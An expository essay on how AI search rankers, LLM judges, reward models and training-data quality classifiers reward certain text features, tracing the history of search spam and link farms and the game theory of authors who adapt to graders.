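# When AI graders shape the content ecosystem that later trains AI

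## AI graders and the path from graded text to training data

An AI grader is a model whose score determines whether a search engine shows or cites a text, whether a training run rewards it, or whether a company keeps it in the data for its next model. Search companies use graders to pick the pages their answers are based on, and AI developers use them to pick the pages new models learn from. Both draw on the same web, so an author who rewrites a page to do better in AI search may also be unintentionally writing training material for a later model, which may then grade pages itself.

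### From a tent review to a training corpus

Suppose the owner of a small camping website spends two wet weeks in a new tent and publishes a review. A stranger then asks Google which light tent stays dry in heavy rain, and an AI-written answer appears above the usual results. Google (2026) published a guide for website owners in May that explains where such answers come from. A model first turns the question into several related searches, a step Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a question about a weedy lawn might produce searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. Google's ordinary ranking systems then fetch pages from its index, and the model uses those pages to write an answer, with links to some of them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation.

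If the search retrieves the tent review but the answer links to two other sites, the reviewer has reason to be concerned. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which 1% of users who saw an AI summary clicked a source cited in it, while 15% clicked an ordinary result when no summary appeared. The paper argues that the few visitors who do click through are unusually valuable, and that a page without a citation gets none of them.

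Site owners have long shaped their pages to rank higher in search results, a practice called search engine optimization (SEO). SEO has always had a dishonest fringe that produces web spam, meaning pages or links intended to rank higher than their value to readers merits. Generative engine optimization (GEO) extends SEO to AI answers by changing pages so that answer systems will retrieve, cite or recommend them. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) describes a growing industry that advises publishers on how to do this.

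So the reviewer changes the title to the question people ask, moves the verdict to the top, and adds a table of weights and prices. Software can do the same job. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that prompts leading language models to explain what an answer engine prefers, condenses the explanations into rules, and rewrites pages to follow them. Google's guide lists rewriting for AI systems among the things site owners can ignore, and gives a first-hand review as a good example of what to publish. But the reviewer can't look inside the ranking system to check that advice, and the editing takes only an afternoon.

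Some weeks later a crawler arrives. A crawl is a bulk copy of web pages. The best-known public crawls come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes a new one about once a month. Its crawler obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site states what crawlers may fetch, and prioritizes sites near the core of the web's network of links. Common Crawl's November 2026 crawl holds 2.2 billion pages. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the August crawl ran for two weeks, reached 40.2 million hosts and included 0.7 billion addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. About two thirds of its 2.14 billion pages had been visited before, so a crawler can copy the tent review both before and after the rewrite.

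A crawler may also never visit a page. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) points out that no later step can help in that case, because a filter can only choose among pages that someone fetched. Marketers have begun to take an interest in crawling too. *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (Burns, 2026) uses the slogan "If you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model" and offers SEO and GEO workers a free guide from Common Crawl on how to stay within its crawler's reach.

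However, developers seldom use a raw crawl as a training corpus, the collection of text from which a model learns. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) notes that they later discard most crawled pages as low in quality. Developers often keep their filtering methods secret, but Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a fairly full account for a model released in November. The company started with 245 billion raw pages from Common Crawl and commercial suppliers. Removing exact duplicates left 97 billion. Software then sorted these into mathematics, code, science and engineering, other English text, and other languages.

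The tent review would go into the general English pile, which held about 101 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Removing near-duplicates cut the pile to 47 trillion tokens, and rules about measurable signals such as document length cut it to 15 trillion. A quality classifier, a small model that scores each page, then reduced it to 6.7 trillion, about one-fifteenth of the original.

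The classifier learns to judge quality from a larger model. Reflection AI prompted a strong language model to judge whether a page was worth keeping, and compared its verdicts with a small hand-picked set of clear cases. The large model then labelled several hundred thousand pages, and the engineers trained the small classifier on those labels so that it could label the remaining pages in the same way. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes an earlier public version of this method, in which the model Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 460,000 pages for educational quality from 0 to 5. A classifier learned to imitate the scores, and a cut-off of 3 reduced the dataset from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

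Reflection's classifier also affected how often a page would appear in training. The engineers split the English web text into twenty tiers by score, kept the top nine, and repeated the highest-scoring tiers up to about twice.

If the tent review gets through, it becomes a tiny part of the 23.8 trillion tokens the new model trains on. One review is unlikely to affect the model, but a writing habit that spreads across millions of pages might. The finished model can then write search answers or label pages for the next classifier.

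### Four kinds of grader

The review passed through several graders, and people use the terms for them loosely. The graders differ in what they score, and even more in who has a reason to adapt to them.

A ranker orders documents for a query, and an LLM ranker uses a large language model to do this. The ranking puts pressure on outside authors. They do not see the score, but they can see whether their page appears in the answer, and they can edit it and try again.

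An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare texts. Because it needs only instructions and no special training, researchers and companies now use judges for much of the work that human assessors used to do. Developers feel most of the pressure, because judges' scores often determine which version of a chatbot a company ships or which search system leads a public ranking. Dietz points out in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that developers also build the same judges into their products, to reorder search results or filter training data, and a judge of the same kind then evaluates the product. In Dietz's deliberately silly comparison, BM25, an old keyword-matching formula, would get a perfect mark if its own top 20 results defined which documents are relevant. Dietz calls the drift of systems towards what their judges recognise the "co-adaptation spiral".

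A reward model learns from preferences, typically people's choices between pairs of answers, and its scores are used to train another model. That other model produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights of the model in training to make high-scoring answers more likely. This happens many thousands of times, so the model adapts to the grader without anyone having to study the grader.

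That makes reward models the most convenient graders to study in a laboratory, but it also limits what we can learn from them about the web. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of authors who write for a ranker, notes that research on reward models mostly concerns a model that changes under training, whereas on the web outside authors change the documents being ranked. A model in training gets a score for every attempt and faces no penalty for writing badly for readers, while an author gets a few noisy, delayed signals and usually still wants someone to read the page.

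Finally, a quality classifier is a small model that scores web pages to decide which of them enter a training corpus. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, explain that running a full-sized language model over a whole crawl would take too much computing power, so developers train a much smaller model to copy its scores. Even the small FineWeb classifier needed 6,000 hours of processor time on advanced chips. Most of the pressure falls on developers, who want the classifier and cut-off that yield the best model. Outside authors aren't told when a page scores 2 and misses the cut, but some of these classifiers are free to download, so anyone could test a page against them. A page can also become adapted to a classifier by accident, if the features that help it in search also raise its classifier score.

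Such overlap is plausible because the graders are often related models. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) describes a field in which language models rank documents, judge the rankings and help people write the documents. If a writer's assistant and the ranker come from the same family of models, the text can drift towards what the ranker scores highly, even if the writer isn't trying to raise the score.

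### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Each of these graders computes a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for its owner's ultimate goal, which is hard to measure.

A parent who wants a child to read more might start paying a small sum for every book the child finishes. Before the payments, the number of finished books was a decent sign of how much the child read. Now thin books with large pictures become attractive, so the count goes up quickly while reading goes up less, perhaps hardly at all. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that pressure to raise a proxy tends to weaken its connection with the goal behind it. Gao and colleagues apply the law to rankers and reward models in similar terms.

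The law implies that a proxy becomes less reliable when people aim for it, but not by how much. The child may well be reading more than before, even if some of the books are thin, and paying per page might have worked better still. The loss depends on how easily people can raise the proxy without serving the goal, so it has to be measured for each grader.

Selecting training data involves several layers of proxies. The developer wants a capable model and uses benchmark scores (results on standard tests) as a proxy for capability. A language model's rating of a page, given under a particular prompt, stands in for the page's contribution to those scores, and the small classifier's output stands in for that rating. Ostendorff uses "quality" to mean only a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for training, so a tent review can be excellent for campers and still score badly.

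### Machine-written, grader-adapted and false text

A text can have any combination of these properties, but public discussion tends to conflate them, usually as "AI slop".

Machine-written text is produced by a model. Grader-adapted text is text that someone wrote or edited to score well with an AI grader, whether or not it is better for readers. False text contains untrue claims. If the tent reviewer moves the verdict to the top by hand because answer engines seem to favour that, the page is grader-adapted, human-written and as true as before. If the reviewer dictates rough notes and a chatbot turns them into paragraphs for a few friends, the result is machine-written but not grader-adapted. If the reviewer never slept in the tent, the review is false whether a person or a model wrote it.

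Researchers who build rewriting tools make the same distinction. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) presents a GEO method. Its ethics statement separates making relevant material more visible from fabricating citations or inserting unsupported claims, and the method's prompts forbid the model to invent quotations, sources or unverifiable numbers. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model restyle web pages as Wikipedia articles, with instructions to preserve the information and change only the presentation. Such instructions do not guarantee accuracy, since models make mistakes when they paraphrase, but any resulting falsehoods are unintended.

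Google's guide also allows writing with AI tools, as long as the result meets the company's general standards. It forbids making separate pages for every variation of a search when the main aim is to manipulate rankings or AI answers.

Each property has to be detected in a different way. Software that detects machine writing will miss the edits the reviewer made by hand, and fact-checking will find no errors in them. Finding grader-adapted text requires other evidence, such as an earlier version of the page or knowledge of what the author was trying to do. The share of web pages that are machine-written therefore doesn't measure how much text has been adapted to graders, although the two kinds of text probably overlap a good deal.

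### The loop and its four links

Put generally, the route of the tent review is a loop with four links:

1. AI graders reward certain features of a text with higher scores.
2. Authors adapt their texts to those features.
3. Some of the adapted text enters the data on which developers train or test models.
4. Later models, and the graders that developers build from them, change as a result.

Each link is a separate empirical claim and needs its own evidence. A researcher can show that a grader rewards a feature by comparing its scores for two versions of a page that differ only in that feature. This test is quick, but it doesn't show whether real authors make the change. To learn that, researchers have to observe authors, or at least their pages, over time. An experiment in which researchers rewrite the pages themselves shows what would happen if authors did the same.

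A page that does well with a ranker still has to be collected by a crawler and accepted by a different grader before it enters training data. A ranker scores a page against a question, while the FineWeb classifier scored educational value without reference to any question. A tent review with a good comparison table could easily do well with the ranker and fail the classifier. Unwanted text that enters training data is called training contamination. A separate concern with test data is evaluation contamination, which covers anything that lets a model score well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Showing that adapted text changes later models requires training models with and without it, in proportions that resemble those of a real corpus.

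The loop could also somewhat improve both the web and the models, for example if graders reward text that puts its verdict at the top and readers like that too.

Good evidence for each of the four links separately would not prove that the loop closes, because every link has to involve the same features. For example, if rankers reward added statistics and authors add them, but the quality classifier filters those pages out, the web changes without affecting the next model.

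## The record of search engines and link spam

Authors were adapting their pages to automatic graders long before language models did the grading. Search engines have ranked web pages since the 1990s, and for nearly as long, site owners have tried to work out what makes a page rank higher. These site owners were in much the same position as the tent reviewer, and web search is the longest-running example of the second link in the loop.

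Over the years, search engines have relied on four signals of a good page: its words, the links that point to it, the amount of content on its site, and the reputation of the site's name. Spammers learned to manufacture all four, and search companies responded with fixes. A fix usually works well at launch because spammers built the existing spam for the old system. Continuing to work after spammers adapt is harder, and few published evaluations run long enough to show whether a fix does.

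### Keywords

Early search engines measured relevance mostly by matching words. A standard formula, TFIDF, multiplies how often a search term occurs on a page by how rare the term is across all pages. A catalogue of spam techniques by Zoltán Gyöngyi and Hector Garcia-Molina of Stanford, published in *First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (Davison, 2005), gives an example. If "apple" makes up 6 of the 30 words on a page, its frequency is 0.2. If 4 of the 40 documents in a collection contain the word, its rarity is 10, and the page scores 2 for the query "apple". The page's author can't change how rare the word is, but can raise the score to 3.3 by adding it six more times.

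Spammers did this on a large scale, often in white text on a white background so that visitors wouldn't notice. Some pasted in whole dictionaries, which helped them rank for rare queries where few real pages competed. Others stuffed the keywords meta tag, a field in a page's code where authors could list its topics. By 2005 search engines gave the field little weight or ignored it. This defence worked because nobody gains from filling in a field that the ranker doesn't use, but it also meant that honest authors could no longer use the field to help search engines classify their pages.

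Filters for repeated words did less well, because spammers hid the repetition by copying news articles and scattering their search terms through the sentences. Spammers also used cloaking, in which a server detects a search engine's crawler and sends it a different page from the one people see. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) lists this kind of hiding as one of the three main categories of web spam, along with content spam and link spam.

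According to *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (2024), search engines can now detect term spam and link spam efficiently. This is believable for crude spam, whose text makes little sense to a human reader, but less reassuring about spam that reads like an ordinary article.

### PageRank and the link farm

In 1998 Larry Page, Sergey Brin and two Stanford colleagues proposed ranking web pages by a signal that a page's author could not produce just by editing its text. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* scored a page by the links it received, giving more weight to links from pages that themselves scored highly. It called some versions of the method "virtually immune to manipulation by commercial interests". To get a high score, a page's owner would have to persuade the owners of one important page or many unimportant ones to link to it, and buying links costs money.

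The claim applied only to personalized versions of PageRank, which start from a page or pages chosen for one user. But according to the same passage, someone could manipulate a version that started from the home page of every web server by setting up many servers and pointing them all at one site.

PageRank imagines a reader who follows a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time the reader spends there. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, give the formula, which with the usual damping factor of 0.85 is:

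r(p) = 0.85 × Σ r(q)/ω(q) + 0.15 × 1/N

Here r(p) is the score of page p, the sum runs over every page q that links to p, ω(q) is the number of links on page q, and N is the number of pages on the web. Each page splits its score equally among the pages it links to. The last term is the share of random jumps that each page receives, whatever its quality.

That last term is what a link farm exploits. Suppose a tent shop sets up 100 pages that link only to the shop's page, which links back to all 100. Nobody else links to any of them. It helps to multiply all scores by N, so that the average page scores 1 and a page with no incoming links scores 0.15. If T is the shop's score and F is the score of each farm page, then:

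F = 0.15 + 0.85 × T/100

T = 0.15 + 0.85 × 100 × F

Substituting the first equation into the second gives T = 12.9 + 0.7225 × T, so T = (1 + 85)/1.85, or about 46.5. The shop scores about 46 times as much as the average page and 310 times as much as a page with no incoming links, even though no outsider has recommended it.

The farm's links move score between pages without adding any. The 101 pages together hold 101 units, the same as 101 average pages, but the shop has nearly half of the total and each farm page has about 0.55. Without the shop's links back to the farm, it would score only 12.9. The shop's score grows almost in proportion to the size of the farm, so 1,000 farm pages would give it about 460.

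Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe this design as one of the best available to a spammer with a fixed number of pages. All the spammer's pages link to the target, the target links back, and no link leads out of the farm. The 1998 argument had relied on manipulation costing money, but they write that such farms, "prohibitively expensive a few years ago", were very common by 2005 because domain names and web hosting had become so cheap.

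Besides building farms, spammers posted links in blog comments, swapped links with each other, and bought expired domain names that old links still pointed to. They also built "honey pots", pages that combined useful content, such as copies of software manuals, with hidden links to spam. People who linked to the manuals unknowingly raised the ranking of the spam. In samples from 2002 and 2003, 7% to 8% of pages and 18% of sites were spam, though the site sample deliberately included many sites with high PageRank.

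### TrustRank and the bought link

TrustRank, the method that Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed in 2004, keeps the PageRank formula but changes where the random jumps go. It works as follows:

1. Run PageRank with every link reversed, so that a site scores highly if its links lead, directly or in several steps, to many other sites.
2. Have an expert inspect the sites at the top of that list and keep the good ones as seeds.
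3. Divide the random jumps equally among the seeds and give every other site none.
4. Run the ordinary PageRank calculation with those jumps.

The idea relies on the observation that good sites seldom link to bad ones. Trust starts at the seeds and passes along links, weakening with each one.

The 0.15 now disappears from both equations for the tent shop's farm, because neither the shop nor its 100 helpers receive any jumps. This leaves T = 0.7225 × T, so the shop's score is zero, and it would still be zero if the farm had a million pages.

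Then the shop buys a link on a trusted site or posts one on an unmoderated message board. If the link passes on an amount e of trust, the equation becomes T = e + 0.7225 × T, and the shop ends up with 3.6 times e. The farm, worthless without the link, now multiplies the trust it receives because that trust circulates among the shop's own pages instead of flowing to other sites.

The amount can be large because a few seeds supply all the trust. With 178 seeds, each holds at least 0.15/178 of the total. If a seed has 50 links and one goes to the shop, that link, amplified by the farm, gives the shop at least 1,600 times the average trust score on a web of 31 million sites. A seed with 5,000 links would give the shop only 16 times the average. Still, TrustRank makes a link from the right site far more valuable than 100 pages of one's own, which gives spammers a strong reason to look for such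 a link.

Gyöngyi and colleagues show the same weakness in a made-up web of seven pages. A bad page with one link from a good page scores 0.13, slightly higher than one of the good pages scores. Another good page, which no other page links to, scores zero.

Their main experiment used everything that the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003, grouped into 31 million sites. The first step, the reversed ranking, favours sites with many useful links, and it let in spammers who had copied an entire web directory, including its links, to pass for such sites. The researchers therefore discarded candidates that no major directory listed, which cut 25,000 sites to about 7,900. They examined the top 1,250 by hand and kept 178, all run by an identifiable body such as a university, a company or a government office.

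To test the result, they sorted the sites by PageRank into 20 buckets, each holding 5% of the total PageRank. The top bucket had 86 sites and the bottom one had 5 million. Gyöngyi, who had learned to recognise spam by watching professionals at work, inspected 50 sites from each bucket. Of the 1,000 sites, 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam.

Almost 20% of the usable sites in PageRank's second bucket were spam, as were about half of those in its ninth and tenth. TrustRank's top five buckets contained virtually no spam, but its advantage shrank in the lower buckets. Good sites made up 86% of the sample sites in TrustRank's top ten buckets, compared with 82% of the whole sample.

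This is a good result for the pages that people are most likely to see. But the spam of August 2003 was designed to beat the rankers of that time, and nobody had yet tried to beat TrustRank, so the experiment could not show how well TrustRank would work against spammers who knew about it.

*Topical TrustRank* (Wu, Goel and Davison, 2006) tested TrustRank on Swiss websites, using a list of known spam from a Swiss search engine. The top ten PageRank buckets contained 90 of the spam sites. TrustRank reduced this to 58, and the best of the paper's own variants, which balanced trust across topics, reduced it to 33. The trusted seed sites came from a topic directory with 20,005 sites, too many to check by hand, and 95 of them were on the spam list. The paper also notes that a seed's domain name can expire and pass to a spammer.

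The method also disadvantages honest authors. In a larger crawl from 2001, Wu and colleagues found that about 80% of pages received no trust at all, because no chain of links led to them from a seed. A new tent review on an unknown site would score zero, as link farms do, however good it was. TrustRank makes spamming harder by requiring a link from a trusted site rather than just some hosted pages, but this improvement lasts only while such links are hard to get.

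### Nofollow and Penguin

Blog comments were the easiest place to get links. A spammer could write a small program that visited thousands of blogs and left a link on each. Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) announced a label, rel="nofollow", that blog software could automatically attach to any link a visitor posted. Google would give labelled links no credit in its rankings. Yahoo, MSN Search and the makers of most popular blogging tools supported the plan.

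Some people doubted from the start that the nofollow label would stop spam comments. Willison (2005), in *rel=“nofollow”*, reported the blogger Mark Pilgrim's prediction that spammers would carry on in the hope of hitting an undefended site, though Willison was more optimistic. A paper on comment spam in Davison's workshop volume noted that many bloggers did not intend to use the label, and that Yahoo's search blog, which had announced it, had not yet adopted it.

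Pilgrim was right about the comments. In 2019 Google closed comments on its own webmaster blog. Search Engine Land's *Nofollow couldn’t save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam* quotes the company's explanation that most comments were "off-topic or even outright spammy".

Where sites used nofollow, it removed the reward for link spam, because labelled links earned no credit however many a spammer posted. It did not stop the spam comments, because posting one more takes almost no effort and a few will always land somewhere without the label. In September 2019, Google added two more labels, one for paid links and one for links posted by users, and began to treat all three as hints about which links to count (Google, 2019).

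Nofollow also works only if the site carrying the link adds it, and the owner of a link farm won't. In April 2012 Google launched Penguin, an update that demoted sites showing signs of manipulative linking, and said that it noticeably affected about 3.1% of English-language queries. After Penguin, a site that bought bad links could lose its ranking as well as its money. Honest site owners also had to worry that a competitor might buy bad links to their sites.

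In September 2016 Google built Penguin into its core ranking system and made it discount bad links instead of demoting the whole site. A spammer who is caught now loses the money spent on the link, and an innocent site with unwanted links should be unaffected.

It is unclear how well this has held. The 3.1% figure describes only the launch, not what spammers did next. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) found spam sites high in search results in 2022 and 2023, but could not determine whether link networks had helped put them there.

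### Content farms and Panda

Companies could also climb the rankings by publishing large numbers of articles. A company could look up what people searched for, pay writers a little for an article on each topic, and collect the advertising revenue. The Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites* (2011) gives eHow as an example of these "content farms". Their pages contained real sentences about the right subject, so they weren't spam in the old sense, but they weren't very useful.

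Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) announced an update, known as Panda, that lowered the ranking of sites with copied or unhelpful content. It noticeably changed the results for 11.8% of US queries. In April, Google extended it to English-language searches worldwide, with additions that affected about another 2% of US queries (Google, 2011). By August it covered most other languages, where it typically changed the results for 6% to 9% of queries, according to Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011).

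These figures measure how much the rankings moved. A browser extension that Google launched a week before Panda provided a more informative figure. It let people block sites from their own results, and Panda lowered 84% of the several dozen sites they blocked most. Google had not used the block data to build Panda, so the overlap was independent evidence that the update matched what people wanted.

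In April, however, Google began using data about blocked sites in the ranking itself in some "high-confidence situations". This may well have improved the results, but the data was no longer a fully independent check on them, and people now had a reason to block their competitors' sites.

None of the 2011 figures show what content farms did afterwards. By the 2020s a similar business was thriving in product reviews.

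### Product reviews and borrowed reputation

A product review can earn money through affiliate links, which pay the website a commission when a reader clicks through and buys something. This gives a site that reviews tents a reason to seek a high search ranking whether or not anyone has tested the tents. Bevendorff and colleagues spent a year measuring the effect on search results.

The researchers wrote 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" and collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They first collected results in August 2022, then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, a period that included eleven substantial Google updates. For comparison, they ran the queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that uses the old keyword formula BM25 on a fixed collection of popular web pages.

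| Source | Pages with affiliate links |
|---|---|
| Bing | 42% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% |
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% |
| ChatNoir | 18% |
| All English pages analysed in ChatNoir's collection | about 2% |

Higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links on average, and their wording was more repetitive. The correlation between rank and affiliate links was almost perfect when averaged over millions of results, but among individual pages it was much too weak to predict where any one of them would rank. These patterns also don't show that the links or the repetition caused the high rankings.

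Over the year, Google's updates reduced affiliate spam. The number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages in its results fell sharply after September 2022, and again after updates in February and April 2023. Several spam sites vanished from the results within two weeks of an update. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly regained ground. Some sites had started as apparently genuine review pages and later switched to mass-produced lists of Amazon products, and others were old domains that had probably been sold or hijacked.

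The study describes a constant struggle between search engines and spammers, with spam entering and leaving the results as each side adjusts. Google's results improved slightly overall, with less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the beginning. Bing cut the number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy pages by almost 70% between February and August 2023, though from a high level. But the pages' vocabulary became steadily more repetitive on all the search engines, so the quality of the text may not have improved along with the spam figures.

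In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *You’re Not Imagining It*, a Google spokesperson objected that the study "looked narrowly at product review content" and did not reflect the quality of Search across billions of daily queries. The spokesperson added that Google had made specific improvements, that the study itself found Google better than its competitors and better than a year earlier, and that many third parties had found its results significantly better in quality for other kinds of query.

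The objection about scope is fair, because searches for product reviews are more lucrative and attract more spam than a search for the boiling point of water. The study also measured affiliate links and word variety, which are proxies for quality, and did not include a survey of shoppers on whether the pages had helped them. But Google did not dispute in its reply that gains fade between updates. That pattern will be harder to check in future because Google has stopped confirming when it updates its treatment of reviews, as Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse* points out.

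Some reviewers had found that they could get a good ranking more quickly by publishing on somebody else's site. *It's the worst quality results on Google I've seen* (Confino, 2024) reports on what the search consultant Lily Ray calls "SEO parasites". A trusted publisher rents out part of its website, and the tenant fills it with affiliate links that benefit from the publisher's name. Ray also blamed a 2023 change in which Google raised the ranking of forums and other user-written pages to show people more first-hand advice. According to Ray, spammers responded by posting their links on Reddit, LinkedIn and anywhere else the new system favoured.

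In March 2024 Google introduced three new spam rules. One banned producing pages in bulk mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or software wrote them. Another banned buying expired domains to exploit their reputation, a trick already in the 2005 catalogue. The third banned renting out a site's reputation in the way Ray described. Google expected these changes, combined with its earlier efforts, to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%, and in April it reported a 45% reduction.

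That is a large effect if the figure is right, but it is Google's own figure, and the announcement gave no method that an outsider could repeat. It also covers only the first weeks, when updates tend to look most effective. Google had to revise the rule on rented reputation within the year. In November 2024, after reviewing sites that had helped produce their tenants' pages, it reworded the rule so that the host's involvement no longer excused a violation. The company has since extended its spam rules to attempts to manipulate AI answers.

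### How far the comparison with AI graders goes

The defences that lasted best made a signal useless to the person faking it. For example, search engines ignored the meta tag and gave no credit for labelled comment links. Defences that relied on recognising bad pages needed constant updating. There is no obvious reason to expect AI graders to be different, since the same people often write the pages and have the same products to sell.

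The older tricks may still work unchanged on AI search. Anything that raises a page in Google's ordinary rankings can also put it among the pages the model uses to write its answer. Links from well-connected sites also make Common Crawl more likely to crawl a page.

ChatNoir returned fewer affiliate pages than the commercial search engines, although its ranking formula is decades old and very easy to fool. Bevendorff and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including its smaller collection and spammers' focus on Google and Bing. A new LLM judge could look robust simply because spammers have not yet targeted it.

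The comparison is weaker for the cost of text. The spammers in the 2005 catalogue produced text quickly by gluing together sentences from other people's pages, and the result was often gibberish. A language model can write a fluent, relevant tent review for a fraction of a cent, so many of the old signs of spam are missing. Cheaper hosting made link farms, once rare, routine, and cheaper text could do something similar for spam content. But honest authors can use the same tools, so a page that cost almost nothing to write isn't necessarily bad.

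The two cases also differ in secrecy. In another paper in Davison's volume, Bifet and colleagues tried to reconstruct Google's ranking formula by comparing the features of pages that ranked higher and lower for the same query, but concluded that those features were not enough to approximate it well. Spammers had the same problem, and learned about the ranker mostly through slow trial and error. Google's ranker is still secret, but a grader such as the FineWeb classifier can be downloaded, so an author can test thousands of drafts on it before publishing anything. Authors may therefore be able to adapt to such a grader faster than spammers adapted to search engines.

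The largest difference from search is that developers train new models on the content AI graders have shaped. Search had a mild version of this feedback, since people link to pages they find through search engines and those links affect later rankings. But the PageRank formula stayed the same however many link farms people built, and Google could remove a farm's effect by dropping it from the index and recalculating the scores. A model trained on a spammer's pages keeps what it learned from them after the pages disappear, and if developers use that model to label data for the next quality classifier, the classifier may learn some of it too.

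## Theory of authors who know how they are graded

Search companies mostly changed their rankers after spammers had learned to beat them. Before launching a grader, a company could instead plan for how authors will adapt to it. Computer scientists have modelled this as a game between the grader's owner and the authors, and have used the models to find when planning ahead works and what burden it puts on honest authors.

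### Strategic classification

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, start with a school that notices that pupils from homes with many books do well, and so counts books when it chooses whom to admit. Books are cheap, and parents can fill an attic with volumes that nobody reads. The game has three steps:

1. The owner publishes a rule that accepts some texts and rejects others.
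2. Each author sees the rule and may change the text, at a cost that both sides know.
3. The grader applies the rule to the changed text.

An author picks the change with the largest gain after costs, or leaves the text alone if no change is worth the money. The owner wants to accept the texts that deserved acceptance before anyone edited them, so the owner looks for the rule that will be most accurate after authors respond to it.

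Suppose a grader scores pages from 0 to 10, and a page deserves to pass if its original score is at least 3. Passing is worth 1 to the author, raising the score by one point takes effort worth c, and the edits don't help readers. A page g points below the passing threshold needs c × g of effort to pass, so editing is worthwhile for the author when g is less than 1/c. If c is 1 and the threshold is 3, authors edit every page that scores between 2 and 3 so that it passes. If an AI tool cuts c to 0.25, editing is worthwhile for any page less than four points short, including a page that scored 0, which needs 0.75 of effort to pass.

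The owner can respond by raising the threshold by 1/c, which puts it just out of reach of the pages that started below 3. Hardt and colleagues prove that no other kind of rule beats a threshold when the cost of revising a text is the difference between fixed values assigned to the old and new versions. In that case, the owner can efficiently find a nearly ideal threshold from labelled examples. For costs in general, no efficient method can reliably come close to the best rule unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

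Hardt and colleagues also tried the approach on review spam from a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when they assumed little gaming and were only roughly right about how hard gaming was.

### What a higher threshold costs honest authors

The higher threshold also applies to pages that deserved to pass all along. If the original scores are evenly spread from 0 to 10, the example works out as follows:

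| | c = 1 | c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Undeserving pages that pass at a threshold of 3 | one third | all |
| Threshold that keeps them out | 4 | 7 |
| Deserving pages that must now edit to pass | 1 in 7 | 4 in 7 |
| Average cost per deserving page | 0.07 | 0.29 |

With the higher threshold, the grader makes no mistakes in either column if every deserving author makes the edits. But cheaper editing has made honest authors worse off, because a page that scored 5 used to pass unedited, and now its author must spend 0.5 on edits that don't help readers.

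Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average in the last row the social burden. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, an owner who gains accuracy by adjusting for gaming always increases this burden. The most accurate rule is the most burdensome of all the rules worth considering. They suggest that owners should often settle for a threshold between the naive one and the most accurate one.

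The burden is heavier for authors who need more effort to raise their scores. Suppose the owner sets the threshold at 7 because most authors have AI tools, but our tent reviewer still writes by hand and needs effort worth 1 to gain each point. Raising a page from 5 to 7 would take effort worth 2 to win a prize worth 1, so the reviewer gives up. Every good hand-written page that scores between 3 and 6 is lost in the same way.

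Giving everyone cheaper tools does not always help. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) proves that in some cases, when an owner subsidises the cost of adapting, nobody gains and some people in both the richer and the poorer group lose, because the owner raises the threshold by more than the subsidy is worth. A subsidy may well help in other cases.

### When adaptation is an improvement

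So far we have assumed that the edits add no value. In practice, a reviewer who wants a higher score might improve the review by testing the tent for another rainy night.

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) distinguish an author's effort, which the grader cannot see, from the features it produces, which are all the grader sees. Their main example is a teacher who grades a test and homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework alone.

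If only the test counts, an hour of cheating earns 3 points and an hour of studying earns 2, so the student cheats. If the test and the other piece of work count equally, an hour of studying earns 4 points in total and an hour of either shortcut earns 3, so the student studies. When points rise in proportion to hours, studying is the best choice as long as neither piece of work counts for more than two thirds of the grade.

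Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that an owner can induce the wanted effort exactly when no other mix of activities produces the same result in less time. Matching one hour of study takes 40 minutes of cheating plus 40 minutes of copying, so the right weights can make studying worthwhile. If a chatbot raised both shortcuts to 5 points an hour, the same result would take only 48 minutes. The student could use the other 12 minutes to earn more points, so no choice of weights would make the student study. When the wanted effort can be induced, a weighted sum of the features is enough, so a more complicated formula can't succeed where every weighted sum fails.

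A grader might score tent reviews on specific detail and agreement with other owners' reports. Camping in the rain helps a reviewer provide both, but a chatbot that has read the other reviews can supply them in seconds, so changing how much each one counts will not get reviewers to test tents again. Whoever runs the grader needs to add a feature that is hard to produce without a tent, such as proof of purchase.

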